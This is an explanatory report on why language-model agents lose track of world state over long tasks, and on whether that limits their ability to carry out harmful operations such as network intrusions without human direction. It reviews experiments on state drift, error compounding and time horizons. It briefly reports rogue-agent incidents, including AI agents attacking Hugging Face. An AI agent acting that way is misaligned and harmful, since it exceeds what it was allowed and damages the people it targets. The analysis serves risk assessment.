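# Long-horizon state tracking as the limit on dangerous AI agent autonomy

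## What does it mean to say that state tracking limits dangerous agents?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and then chooses again. Businesses increasingly give agents software, research and system administration work that lasts for days. To do this work, an agent must keep track of what it has done, what has changed in the meantime and what remains to be done. Language models tend to lose track of these things, and some prominent critics consider this one of the deepest weaknesses of current AI.

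A long harmful operation, such as an intrusion into a company's network, requires the same kind of state tracking as a long useful one. Agents may fail at such operations mainly because they lose track, and less because they lack technical skill or because somebody stops them. If so, the protection is temporary, since AI companies have commercial reasons to make their agents better at keeping track.

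### A week-long server migration

Suppose a company gives an agent one week to move its online shop from an old server to a new one. The agent has to list what runs on the old server, copy the customer database, install the shop's programs on the new server, test them, redirect visitors on Saturday night and then erase the old server. None of these steps would be hard for a competent engineer.

The language model in this arrangement only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), builds its input, runs its tools and stores its records. On each turn, the harness combines the instructions, the recent record and any saved notes into one input. The model responds with, say, a command that lists the tables in the database. The harness runs the command on the server and adds the output to the record. A migration like this might take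 400 turns, and the model retains nothing from earlier turns except what the harness includes in its input again.

The context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time, soon becomes a problem, because the logs of one large database copy can fill much of it. When the record of the run outgrows the window, the harness usually uses compaction, which replaces the record with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) points out that before a long task ends, the process running the agent will stop, some component will fail, and the person in charge will go home. The researchers, at Salesforce, ran an agent for ten days on a roughly similar task, reproducing a published machine-learning result, while a person checked on it once a day. The agent's context reset 47 times, so the model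 had to pick up the work from files about five times a day.

The agent has to use those files to recover the world state, which is the set of facts about the environment and the task that determine the next correct action. For the migration, these include which tables have reached the new server, which password the database currently accepts, whether customers are still placing orders on the old machine, and whether the last successful test came before or after the last change to the programs.

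### Keeping a belief about a world that moves

State tracking means keeping the agent's picture of the world correct as its actions and outside events change the world. The agent sees only what its commands report on, so it can miss outside changes. For example, a colleague replaces the database password on Wednesday. Orders also keep arriving at the old server all week, so Tuesday's copy is out of date by Wednesday morning.

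Engineers had a precise account of this problem long before language models. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information, an agent never has direct access to the state. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. (The word implies nothing about a mind.) After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief b like this:

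new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability of each new state s′, given what the agent believed and what it did. The factor in front corrects this prediction according to how well each state would explain what the agent then saw. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose the agent left the database copy running overnight, and in the morning it assigns probability 0.9 to the copy having finished and 0.1 to it having crashed halfway. It checks the copying program, which is no longer running. That would be true in either case, so the probability that the copy finished stays at 0.9. Then it compares the number of rows in the two databases. If the numbers match 99% of the time after a finished copy and 5% of the time after a crash, a match raises the probability to 0.994 and a mismatch lowers it to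 about 0.09. Good state tracking depends a great deal on going on to run the second check.

A language-model agent usually holds its belief as text rather than in this form. Its notes contain the line "database copied", without a probability and often without the time of the last check. The preprint *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses sₜ for the true state at step t and ŝₜ for the agent's textual version of it. The agent produces each new version from the old one, the latest observation and its previous action: ŝₜ = f(ŝₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁). A function D(sₜ, ŝₜ) gives the share of relevant facts that are missing from the text or wrong in it, and summing D over all steps gives the total drift of the run. State drift means that D stays above zero.

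State tracking is different from memory, planning, judgement and learning on the job, though it is easily confused with them. Memory stores facts. An agent can have an accurate record of Monday's password and still be locked out on Thursday because the password has since changed. Planning works out which actions, in which order, lead from the present state to the goal. An agent that schedules the erasure of the old server before the tests has a bad plan even if every fact in its notes is right. Judgement determines what matters and what is good enough. If 40 rows out of two million fail to arrive, somebody has to decide whether the loss is negligible or means 40 lost customers, and tracking can't settle that. Learning on the job is a lasting change in what the agent can do, as when an engineer reads the company's unusual log format faster on Friday than on Monday.

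In practice these abilities depend on each other. An agent with good judgement checks the row counts more often, and a sensible plan leaves time for checking. That will make it hard to tell which ability was missing in any given failure.

### Long tasks and dangerous autonomy

The length of a task can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ. The step horizon is the number of dependent steps an agent can carry out before its chance of full success falls below a set level. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no repairs, has a step horizon of 68 at the 50% level, which is less than a fifth of the steps in the migration. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a set probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours finishes about half of the tasks that take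 a skilled person 20 hours.

Both measures differ from calendar time. The migration lasts seven days, but much of that is waiting for copies to finish, and an engineer might do 20 hours of work. Nijkamp and colleagues use "horizon" in another sense, to mean the length of the run an agent must sustain, counted in actions, text or elapsed time. We can therefore infer little about an agent's time horizon from a report that it "worked for a week".

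Dangerous autonomy is the ability to carry out a seriously harmful operation from start to finish without human direction. Writing one piece of malicious code for a criminal does not show that a model has this ability, because the criminal still runs the operation. An agent that breaks into a network but then needs a person to tell it what to do next also lacks it. A model trained to refuse such work may still have the ability. AI companies' safety frameworks divide dangerous autonomy into narrower categories.

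The server migration is a fair stand-in for such an operation because an intrusion is also a long series of dependent steps on machines that other people keep changing. An intruder has to know which accounts it controls and which passwords still work. Most of the differences between the two tasks make the intruder's tracking harder. Unlike the migrating agent, it has no colleague to ask what happened on Wednesday, and the defenders may change things to throw it out. However, an attacker may be content with one success in many tries, while the company wants its migration to work the first time.

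### A test for bottlenecks

In this report, a bottleneck is the component whose improvement alone would raise overall success the most, not just any serious weakness. We can identify it by asking, for each component, how much overall success would rise if that component were perfect and the others stayed the same.

In a toy model, an agent succeeds at a long operation if its skill, judgement and state tracking all hold up throughout, and fails otherwise. Skill, the ability to perform the individual technical steps, holds up with probability 0.9, judgement with probability 0.6 and state tracking with probability 0.7. If the three fail independently, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378.

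| | Skill | Judgement | State tracking | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.378 |
| Perfect skill | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Perfect state tracking | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Perfect judgement | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

In this example, judgement is the bottleneck. State tracking also limits the agent, and perfecting it would raise success by more than two fifths, but perfecting judgement would raise it more. Once judgement is perfect, state tracking becomes the bottleneck. Which component is the bottleneck always depends on how good the others are.

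Counting the failures in which state tracking breaks down is not enough to show how much it limits the agent. With the same numbers, 622 of 1,000 runs fail, and state tracking breaks down in 300 of those, nearly half. Yet perfect state tracking would rescue only 162 runs, about a quarter of the failures, because in the other 138 runs where it broke down, the agent's skill or judgement failed as well.

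The toy model treats its components as independent. In real agents they are probably correlated, and better judgement would improve tracking by prompting more checks. The toy agent also fails as soon as anything goes wrong, while a real one may notice that the shop is down and fix it. The model also ignores the length of the operation. Suppose the operation takes two weeks, the risk of losing track is the same each week, and the agent faces the hard judgement only once. The probability that it keeps track throughout is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the 0.6 for judgement, so state tracking becomes the bottleneck. This is probably the best reason to take state tracking seriously as a limit on long operations in particular.

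Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. Five independent runs of the toy agent give a 0.91 probability of at least one success. A component that only makes an agent unreliable is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying, unless failed attempts alert the defenders. The toy also leaves out some obstacles to a harmful operation: the model's refusals, limits on the money and computers it can get, the people who watch it, and the target's defences. If included, any of these could have a value below 0.6.

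### Three claims

With these definitions, the idea that state tracking limits dangerous agents splits into three different claims.

- The main-limit claim: perfect state tracking, with everything else unchanged, would raise agents' success at seriously harmful operations more than perfection in any other component would.
- The several-limits claim: poor state tracking does hold agents back from such operations, but at least one other component holds them back as much or more.
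- The source-of-harm claim: an agent that loses track can itself do serious damage, whether or not anyone wanted any.

The main-limit claim and the several-limits claim can't both be true, but the source-of-harm claim is compatible with either. In the migration, the source-of-harm claim describes a case where the copy crashes halfway, the agent's notes still contain the line "database copied", and the agent erases the old server on schedule.

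Much of policy depends on which claims are true. If state tracking is the main limit, then scores on tests of it might serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes early enough for people to respond before a danger appears. If lost state is a major source of harm, a rise in those scores would partly be good news, because agents would erase fewer databases.

### Who has argued for something like this

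The writers who come closest to claiming that state tracking is the main limit are arguing about what agents can do in general. Extending their argument to harmful operations requires assuming that those operations depend on the missing ability as much as ordinary work does.

*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, a single-author paper from January 2026, makes the claim most directly. It argues that agents fail at long tasks because their text description of the world stops matching the world, and it distinguishes this from bad reasoning, hallucination and short memory. An agent reasons from its own notes, so if the notes are consistent with each other, its reasoning will look sound at every step, however wrong the notes have become. For example, the migrating agent's inference from "database copied" to "safe to erase" is logical even if the first note is wrong.

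To test this, the author ran gemma-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on two text-based tasks. One required a series of subtasks in a fixed order. In the other, resources could become unavailable without the agent seeing it. Drift appeared early in both tasks and persisted, and a version of the agent that kept more of its earlier notes drifted almost identically. The author concludes that natural language is a structurally poor medium for holding state, and that agents should treat their notes as hypotheses and check them regularly. The evidence for this broad conclusion is slight. Every run failed, so there were no successes to compare with the failures, and the author measured coherent reasoning only by the length of the model's reasoning text. The author also attributes the drift to changes that the agent had not observed, and keeping more notes could not have recorded those changes.

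A broader version of the argument concerns world models. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay from mid-2025, uses the term for a lasting internal representation of some part of the world that a system can update as things change. State tracking maintains nearly the same thing. Classical software has such representations by design. A chess program stores the position of every piece and updates it after every move, as Alan Turing's program did on paper in the 1940s. A language model has no identifiable store of this kind. Marcus argues that it plays the opening of a chess game using statistics, since its training data contains those moves many times, but starts making illegal moves by the middle of the game, when there are billions of possible positions. In one example, ChatGPT correctly explains that a queen cannot jump over a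 knight, then makes that move in an actual game.

The examples come from 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, but Marcus considers the fault a design flaw that affects everything language models do, including their work as agents. He sees it as a danger rather than a safeguard, because a system without a stable model of its situation cannot reliably follow its instructions. His view is therefore closer to the claim that poor state tracking is a source of harm.

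In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) explicitly identify state tracking as a weakness of language models. They accept that these models represent some facts about entities and places internally. But they argue that training a model to predict the next word rewards plausible text, and doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly update its internal picture as the world described in the text changes. They wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, with direct access to the game's exact state, won about 79% of their games. Language models working from text won 11%, and their mistakes included making invalid moves and losing track of the game's state. The reinforcement learning agents had trained on the game as well as having its exact state, so the gap can't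 all be attributed to state tracking.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds world models, argues that agents need to predict the effects of their actions. He defines a world model as a system that takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that almost no present agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His slides contrast two designs (LeCun, *World Models*, 2026). Agents that use language models go straight from a state to an action without being able to predict its effect. The alternative searches through possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks one that serves the task within safety limits. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*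 that the second design is the only way to build a reliable agent.

LeCun's complaint is about the prediction step, P(s′ | s, a), in the belief update above. An agent needs that step to plan, but also to track the state whenever it acts and cannot see the result at once. LeCun draws no conclusion about dangerous autonomy from this. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them.

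In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes an argument about continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, which readers can easily confuse with state tracking. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and having the next student start with only written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Similarly, an agent could track the state of the server migration perfectly and still be no better at migrations at the end of the week.

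One of Patel's examples does fall on the border. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because compaction had dropped the reason for the improvement from the summary. He also thought the arrival of continual learning would cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, since copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job. But he expected plenty of warning from early versions that only half worked.

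Others doubted that the obstacle was so large. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel has since changed his forecast more than his diagnosis. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. Later the same month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can’t be my video editor."

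Nijkamp and colleagues argue that before an agent can learn continually, it has to run continually without forgetting. They hold that this ability comes from the harness, not the model. Their agent ran for ten days without updating its model's weights, but it wrote down rules after its mistakes, and those rules changed how it worked for the rest of the run.

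## Why do language models lose track as a run gets longer?

Nijkamp and colleagues credit the harness with an agent's ability to run for days, but the model still has to work out the world state from the text the harness gives it. Most current language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all parts of the text at once and can build on the results of the layer below. Each pass through the stack produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 60 layers therefore does at most 60 rounds of work per token, however many events the input describes.

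### Shuffled cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 2. The order changes from ABCDE to DBCAE, then DECAB, then DECBA, and finally EDCBA. Following the swaps like this takes four steps in sequence, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

Combining the swaps in pairs is quicker. The first two swaps together exchange position 1 with 4 and position 2 with 5. The last two together exchange 4 with 5 and 1 with 2. Two people could work out these combined moves at the same time, and a second round would join them, so that the cup that starts in position 1 goes to 4 and then to 5. Each round halves the number of moves left to combine, so 400 swaps need only nine rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers in a finished model stays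 the same.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, in a standard mathematical idealisation, can compute in one pass only what a threshold circuit of constant depth can. A threshold circuit is a network of gates that each count their active inputs and compare the count with a set number. The problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. The five-cup problem belongs to a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every other problem in NC¹, including evaluating logical formulas and simulating any machine with a fixed number of states, can be turned into a five-cup problem.

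If constant-depth circuits could solve the five-cup problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe these circuits can't, though this was still unproved in August 2026. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass. A constant-depth circuit can follow three cups, because that problem has a shortcut that needs only counting. Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty later proved a similar limit for state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running state from one token to the next.

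The limit is weaker for actual agents than it sounds. A transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, and nine rounds are not many for a model with dozens of layers.

Written reasoning also removes the limit in principle. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, that order becomes part of its input, and the next pass only has to apply one swap to it. Each pass does the same small amount of work, however long the sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states.

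Most agents now reason in writing before they act, so the limit on a single pass matters mainly when a model has to infer a state without writing out intermediate steps. This would happen if the migrating agent read a log of 300 commands and immediately named the tables that had reached the new server.

### What trained models learn to do

Training may not find a method even if a network could in principle carry it out. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied what small transformers learn when trained on a million sequences, each with 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the objects' order after every shuffle without writing out any reasoning. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

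The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the current order from each layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. They also ran a model on a sequence with an altered first shuffle, copied in some activations from the unaltered run, and checked which copies restored the original answer.

No model showed any sign of following the shuffles one at a time. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles and then combined the results, as in the quick method for the cups. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest. Which method a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and initial weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training examples.

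With either method, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. The models that first worked out odd or even generally failed at shorter lengths than the others. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these methods to follow situations in ordinary text. Still, the steep drop suggests that a model can track state almost perfectly at familiar lengths without learning a procedure that works at every length.

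### Small errors multiply

Writing down each state turns one hard problem into many easy ones, but the model can get any of them wrong. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting t steps right is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. To find the step horizon for a success level s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

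t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The chance of success is still just above one half after 68 steps and falls below it at the 69th. For p = 0.999, the result is about 693 steps. The last column below applies the formula to the 400-turn server migration, counting each turn as one step.

| Accuracy per step | Step horizon at 50% | Step horizon at 80% | Chance of 400 correct steps |
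|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 96% |

Alaswad and colleagues use this reasoning against language models, since the chance of staying on a valid path shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the step horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

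The same arithmetic applies to harmful operations. If errors of this kind were all that stopped an agent from completing a 400-step intrusion, raising its accuracy on each step by less than one percentage point would increase its chance of success from 2% to 67%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Experiments contradict all three assumptions. Declining accuracy and dependent errors make long runs harder than the formula predicts, while repairs make them easier.

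### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan or because they cannot carry out a plan. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter English words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

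In the first experiment, the researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having given every total correctly. Larger models kept correct totals for more turns, although the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have.

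To find the source of the errors, Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when the researchers supplied each number and asked for a running total, and much faster when the models also had to look up the numbers. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is managing the state, particularly while doing something else.

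This is good evidence that poor state tracking alone can ruin a long task, even when each step is trivial. It is weaker evidence of how often poor tracking ruins real tasks, where the steps are harder and an agent can save its total to a file.

### Errors that cause more errors

The models in the first experiment also became less accurate on individual turns as the run went on. This may have been because the input was getting longer, because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes, or both.

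Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history. They gave models a record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline from the first turn had to come from length. In that case the large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But each of these models did worse as the researchers added more errors to the history.

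The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its input. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when the input contains good examples, but it also means that an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that errors are independent.

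The effect largely disappeared in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. At turn 100, the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models was stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest this is partly because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly. They also point to the setup, which removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the model started its reasoning afresh each turn.

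Other remedies helped less. Telling models to check the previous total on every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model just the last few turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything that matters from earlier turns. No single number captures the state of a server migration, so summaries of its history can go wrong.

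Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These are subjective estimates, and an agent may also repeat itself because it has found no better approach.

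The researchers also measured how many words a model could look up and add within a single turn while remaining at least 80% accurate. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. The theory of circuits doesn't explain this failure, since adding a list of numbers is a problem in TC⁰ that a single pass could in principle solve. With written reasoning, the best models of 2025 did far better:

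| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from solving the compounding formula for p, so it includes the effect of any errors a model caught while reasoning. All four models are now several generations old, but even in 2025 the best model could carry out more simple steps in a row than the whole migration requires. An agent that fails such a task after a few dozen turns probably isn't failing at such simple bookkeeping.

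### The same steps in a longer task

Reasoning models may avoid self-conditioning and still get worse as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this by giving models the same steps as part of a shorter and a longer task. Each task was a chain of small calculations in which the model multiplied its previous result by one number from a list and added another. A 48-step task began with the same 24 calculations as its 24-step counterpart, so any difference in performance on those steps had to come from the surrounding task.

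Zhao first ran Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, eight times on each of 100 chains at both lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments showed the same effect. The effect was largest in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

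The main cause was the longer lists of numbers that come with longer tasks. In the experiment that separated the causes, these lists accounted for essentially the whole drop in performance for Qwen3-8B. They added only 144 tokens to the input, far below the lengths at which researchers usually look for problems with long inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and most of the rest came with having to produce more results.

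Errors also became more common later in a run. If the second 24 steps of a 48-step task had been no riskier than the first 24, the chance of getting all 48 right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. An agent at work would have to find out what the correct state is before it could restart this way.

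The experiments used small open models doing sums, and accuracy also fell somewhat on a set of 24 independent calculations when Zhao made it longer. The effect therefore isn't specific to keeping state. Still, the results show that we can't treat p as a fixed property of a model, measure it on short tasks and then raise it to any power.

### What repair changes

The third assumption, that a mistake is never repaired, makes the formula too pessimistic. The migrating agent, for example, may later compare the row counts and rerun a failed copy.

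Consider an agent whose picture of the world is either correct or wrong. If it is correct, it becomes wrong at the next step with probability 0.01. If it is wrong, the agent notices and repairs it at the next step with probability 0.2. Write c(t) for the probability that the picture is correct after t steps. Then:

c(t+1) = 0.99 × c(t) + 0.2 × (1 − c(t))

The first term covers a correct picture that stays correct, and the second a wrong one that the agent repairs. In the long run c stops changing. Setting c(t+1) equal to c(t) and solving gives:

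c = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.952

The agent's picture is therefore correct about 95% of the time, however long the run lasts. Over the migration's 400 steps, the agent would lose track about four times and spend around 19 steps with a wrong picture. An agent with the same error rate but no way to repair its picture would have a 2% chance of still being correct at the end.

Some mistakes, such as erasing the old server too early, can't be undone. If each step with a wrong picture also has a 0.02 probability of such a fatal action, about one error in eleven ends the run before the agent repairs it. The chance of success again declines exponentially, but much more slowly than without repair. The step horizon at 50% is about 800, compared with 69 without repair, and the agent has a 71% chance of getting through 400 steps. For an intruder, an error that sets off an alarm may also end the run.

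How often an agent repairs its mistakes matters about as much as how often it makes them. If the repair rate in the first version of the model falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the agent's picture is correct only half the time. Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after a mistake, so it also tends to make the picture correct less often.

How well a model repairs its mistakes also depends on the feedback it gets from its environment. In the running-sum experiments, models could check their work only with their own arithmetic, and checking helped little. A real server returns error messages and row counts. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, compared 31 failed runs of a 2023 GPT-4 model with 32 failed runs of a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that didn't work, while the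 later model was much better at adapting to mistakes. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

An intruder often works in an environment of that second kind, because a compromised network doesn't show which accounts the defenders have begun to watch. Agents may therefore correct fewer of their errors during an intrusion than in ordinary software work. This is a guess that still needs to be tested in realistic networks.

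### Do agents have a half-life?

Kwa and colleagues also ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a skilled person. Success became rarer as tasks got longer, which is the basis of the time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. An agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. It then has a half-life h, like a radioactive atom, and succeeds at a task of length t with this probability:

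S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the same compounding formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps and the 50% time horizon as the half-life. It would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a sixteen-hour one, since a 50% chance of completing the first implies only a 25% chance of completing the second. Ord took the rough fit with METR's data as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

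If the hazard is constant, the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which makes it about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which survival researchers use when risk changes with time:

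S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The observed ratio of four to six between the two time horizons fits this, since it corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.8 to 0.6. He suggested that those who get through the early part of a task tend to finish it, and that people are better than agents at correcting errors along the way. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but κ had hardly changed.

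This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate and accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the risk of failure falls systematically during a task. He also warned against relying on any of these curves for high levels of reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but implies a 99% time horizon twenty times as long.

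Time horizon estimates for the newest models are particularly fragile because these models now solve most of METR's tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A falling hazard would be odd given the experiments with sums, in which models made more errors as they went on. The likely explanation is that METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard. When the tasks are one hour long, it completes 80% of the easier kind and 20% of the harder kind, an average of 50%. At two hours it completes 64% and 4%, an average of 34%. If the hazard were constant for the whole set, the average at two hours would be 25%. The hazard seems to fall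 only because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since proved it. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it was for the models in Kwa and colleagues' data, then a log-logistic curve of the kind METR uses is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. More data of the same kind therefore can't show which is right.

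Running each task more than once does help, because agreement between attempts shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and a statistician can correct for that. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. If it has an even chance of success on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the others, both attempts will succeed half of the time.

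When Zhao did this with METR's data, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared. In the older of two data sets, the hazard even seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer set, Zhao could make the same comparison for five strong models, and three showed a rise. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strong models in that set clearly showed a rise.

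Even this correction works only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments with chains of calculations show that it isn't always. If long tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they come with more files and longer instructions, an agent's success rate will fall steeply with length even if the agent never loses track of anything. Zhao therefore recommends that benchmarks record at fixed checkpoints whether a run is still correct, and include tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

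## How well do agents keep track in tests built to measure it?

The checkpoints Zhao recommends would show when an agent's work goes wrong, but a test needs several other features to show that the agent lost track and that this caused the failure. Most published tests have only some of these features.

### What a valid test needs

A test designer has to control how many dependent steps the task requires. Counting the steps an agent took is a poor substitute, because errors may have made the run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

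The task should get longer without getting harder in other ways. For the server migration, a tester could compare a shop with 40 database tables to one with 400, all equally easy to copy. If the bigger shop also used an obscure kind of database, a lower score might only mean that the agent didn't know how to work with that database.

The tester also has to compare what the agent believes with the true state during the run. Halfway through the migration, for example, the tester could ask the agent which tables have reached the new server and then check the server. The final result can't show whether the agent kept track, because an agent can lose track and still succeed by luck, or keep track and fail because of a bad decision.

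The tester could measure how much poor tracking lowers an agent's success rate by running the same agent again with a correct status report added to its input on every turn, then comparing the two rates.

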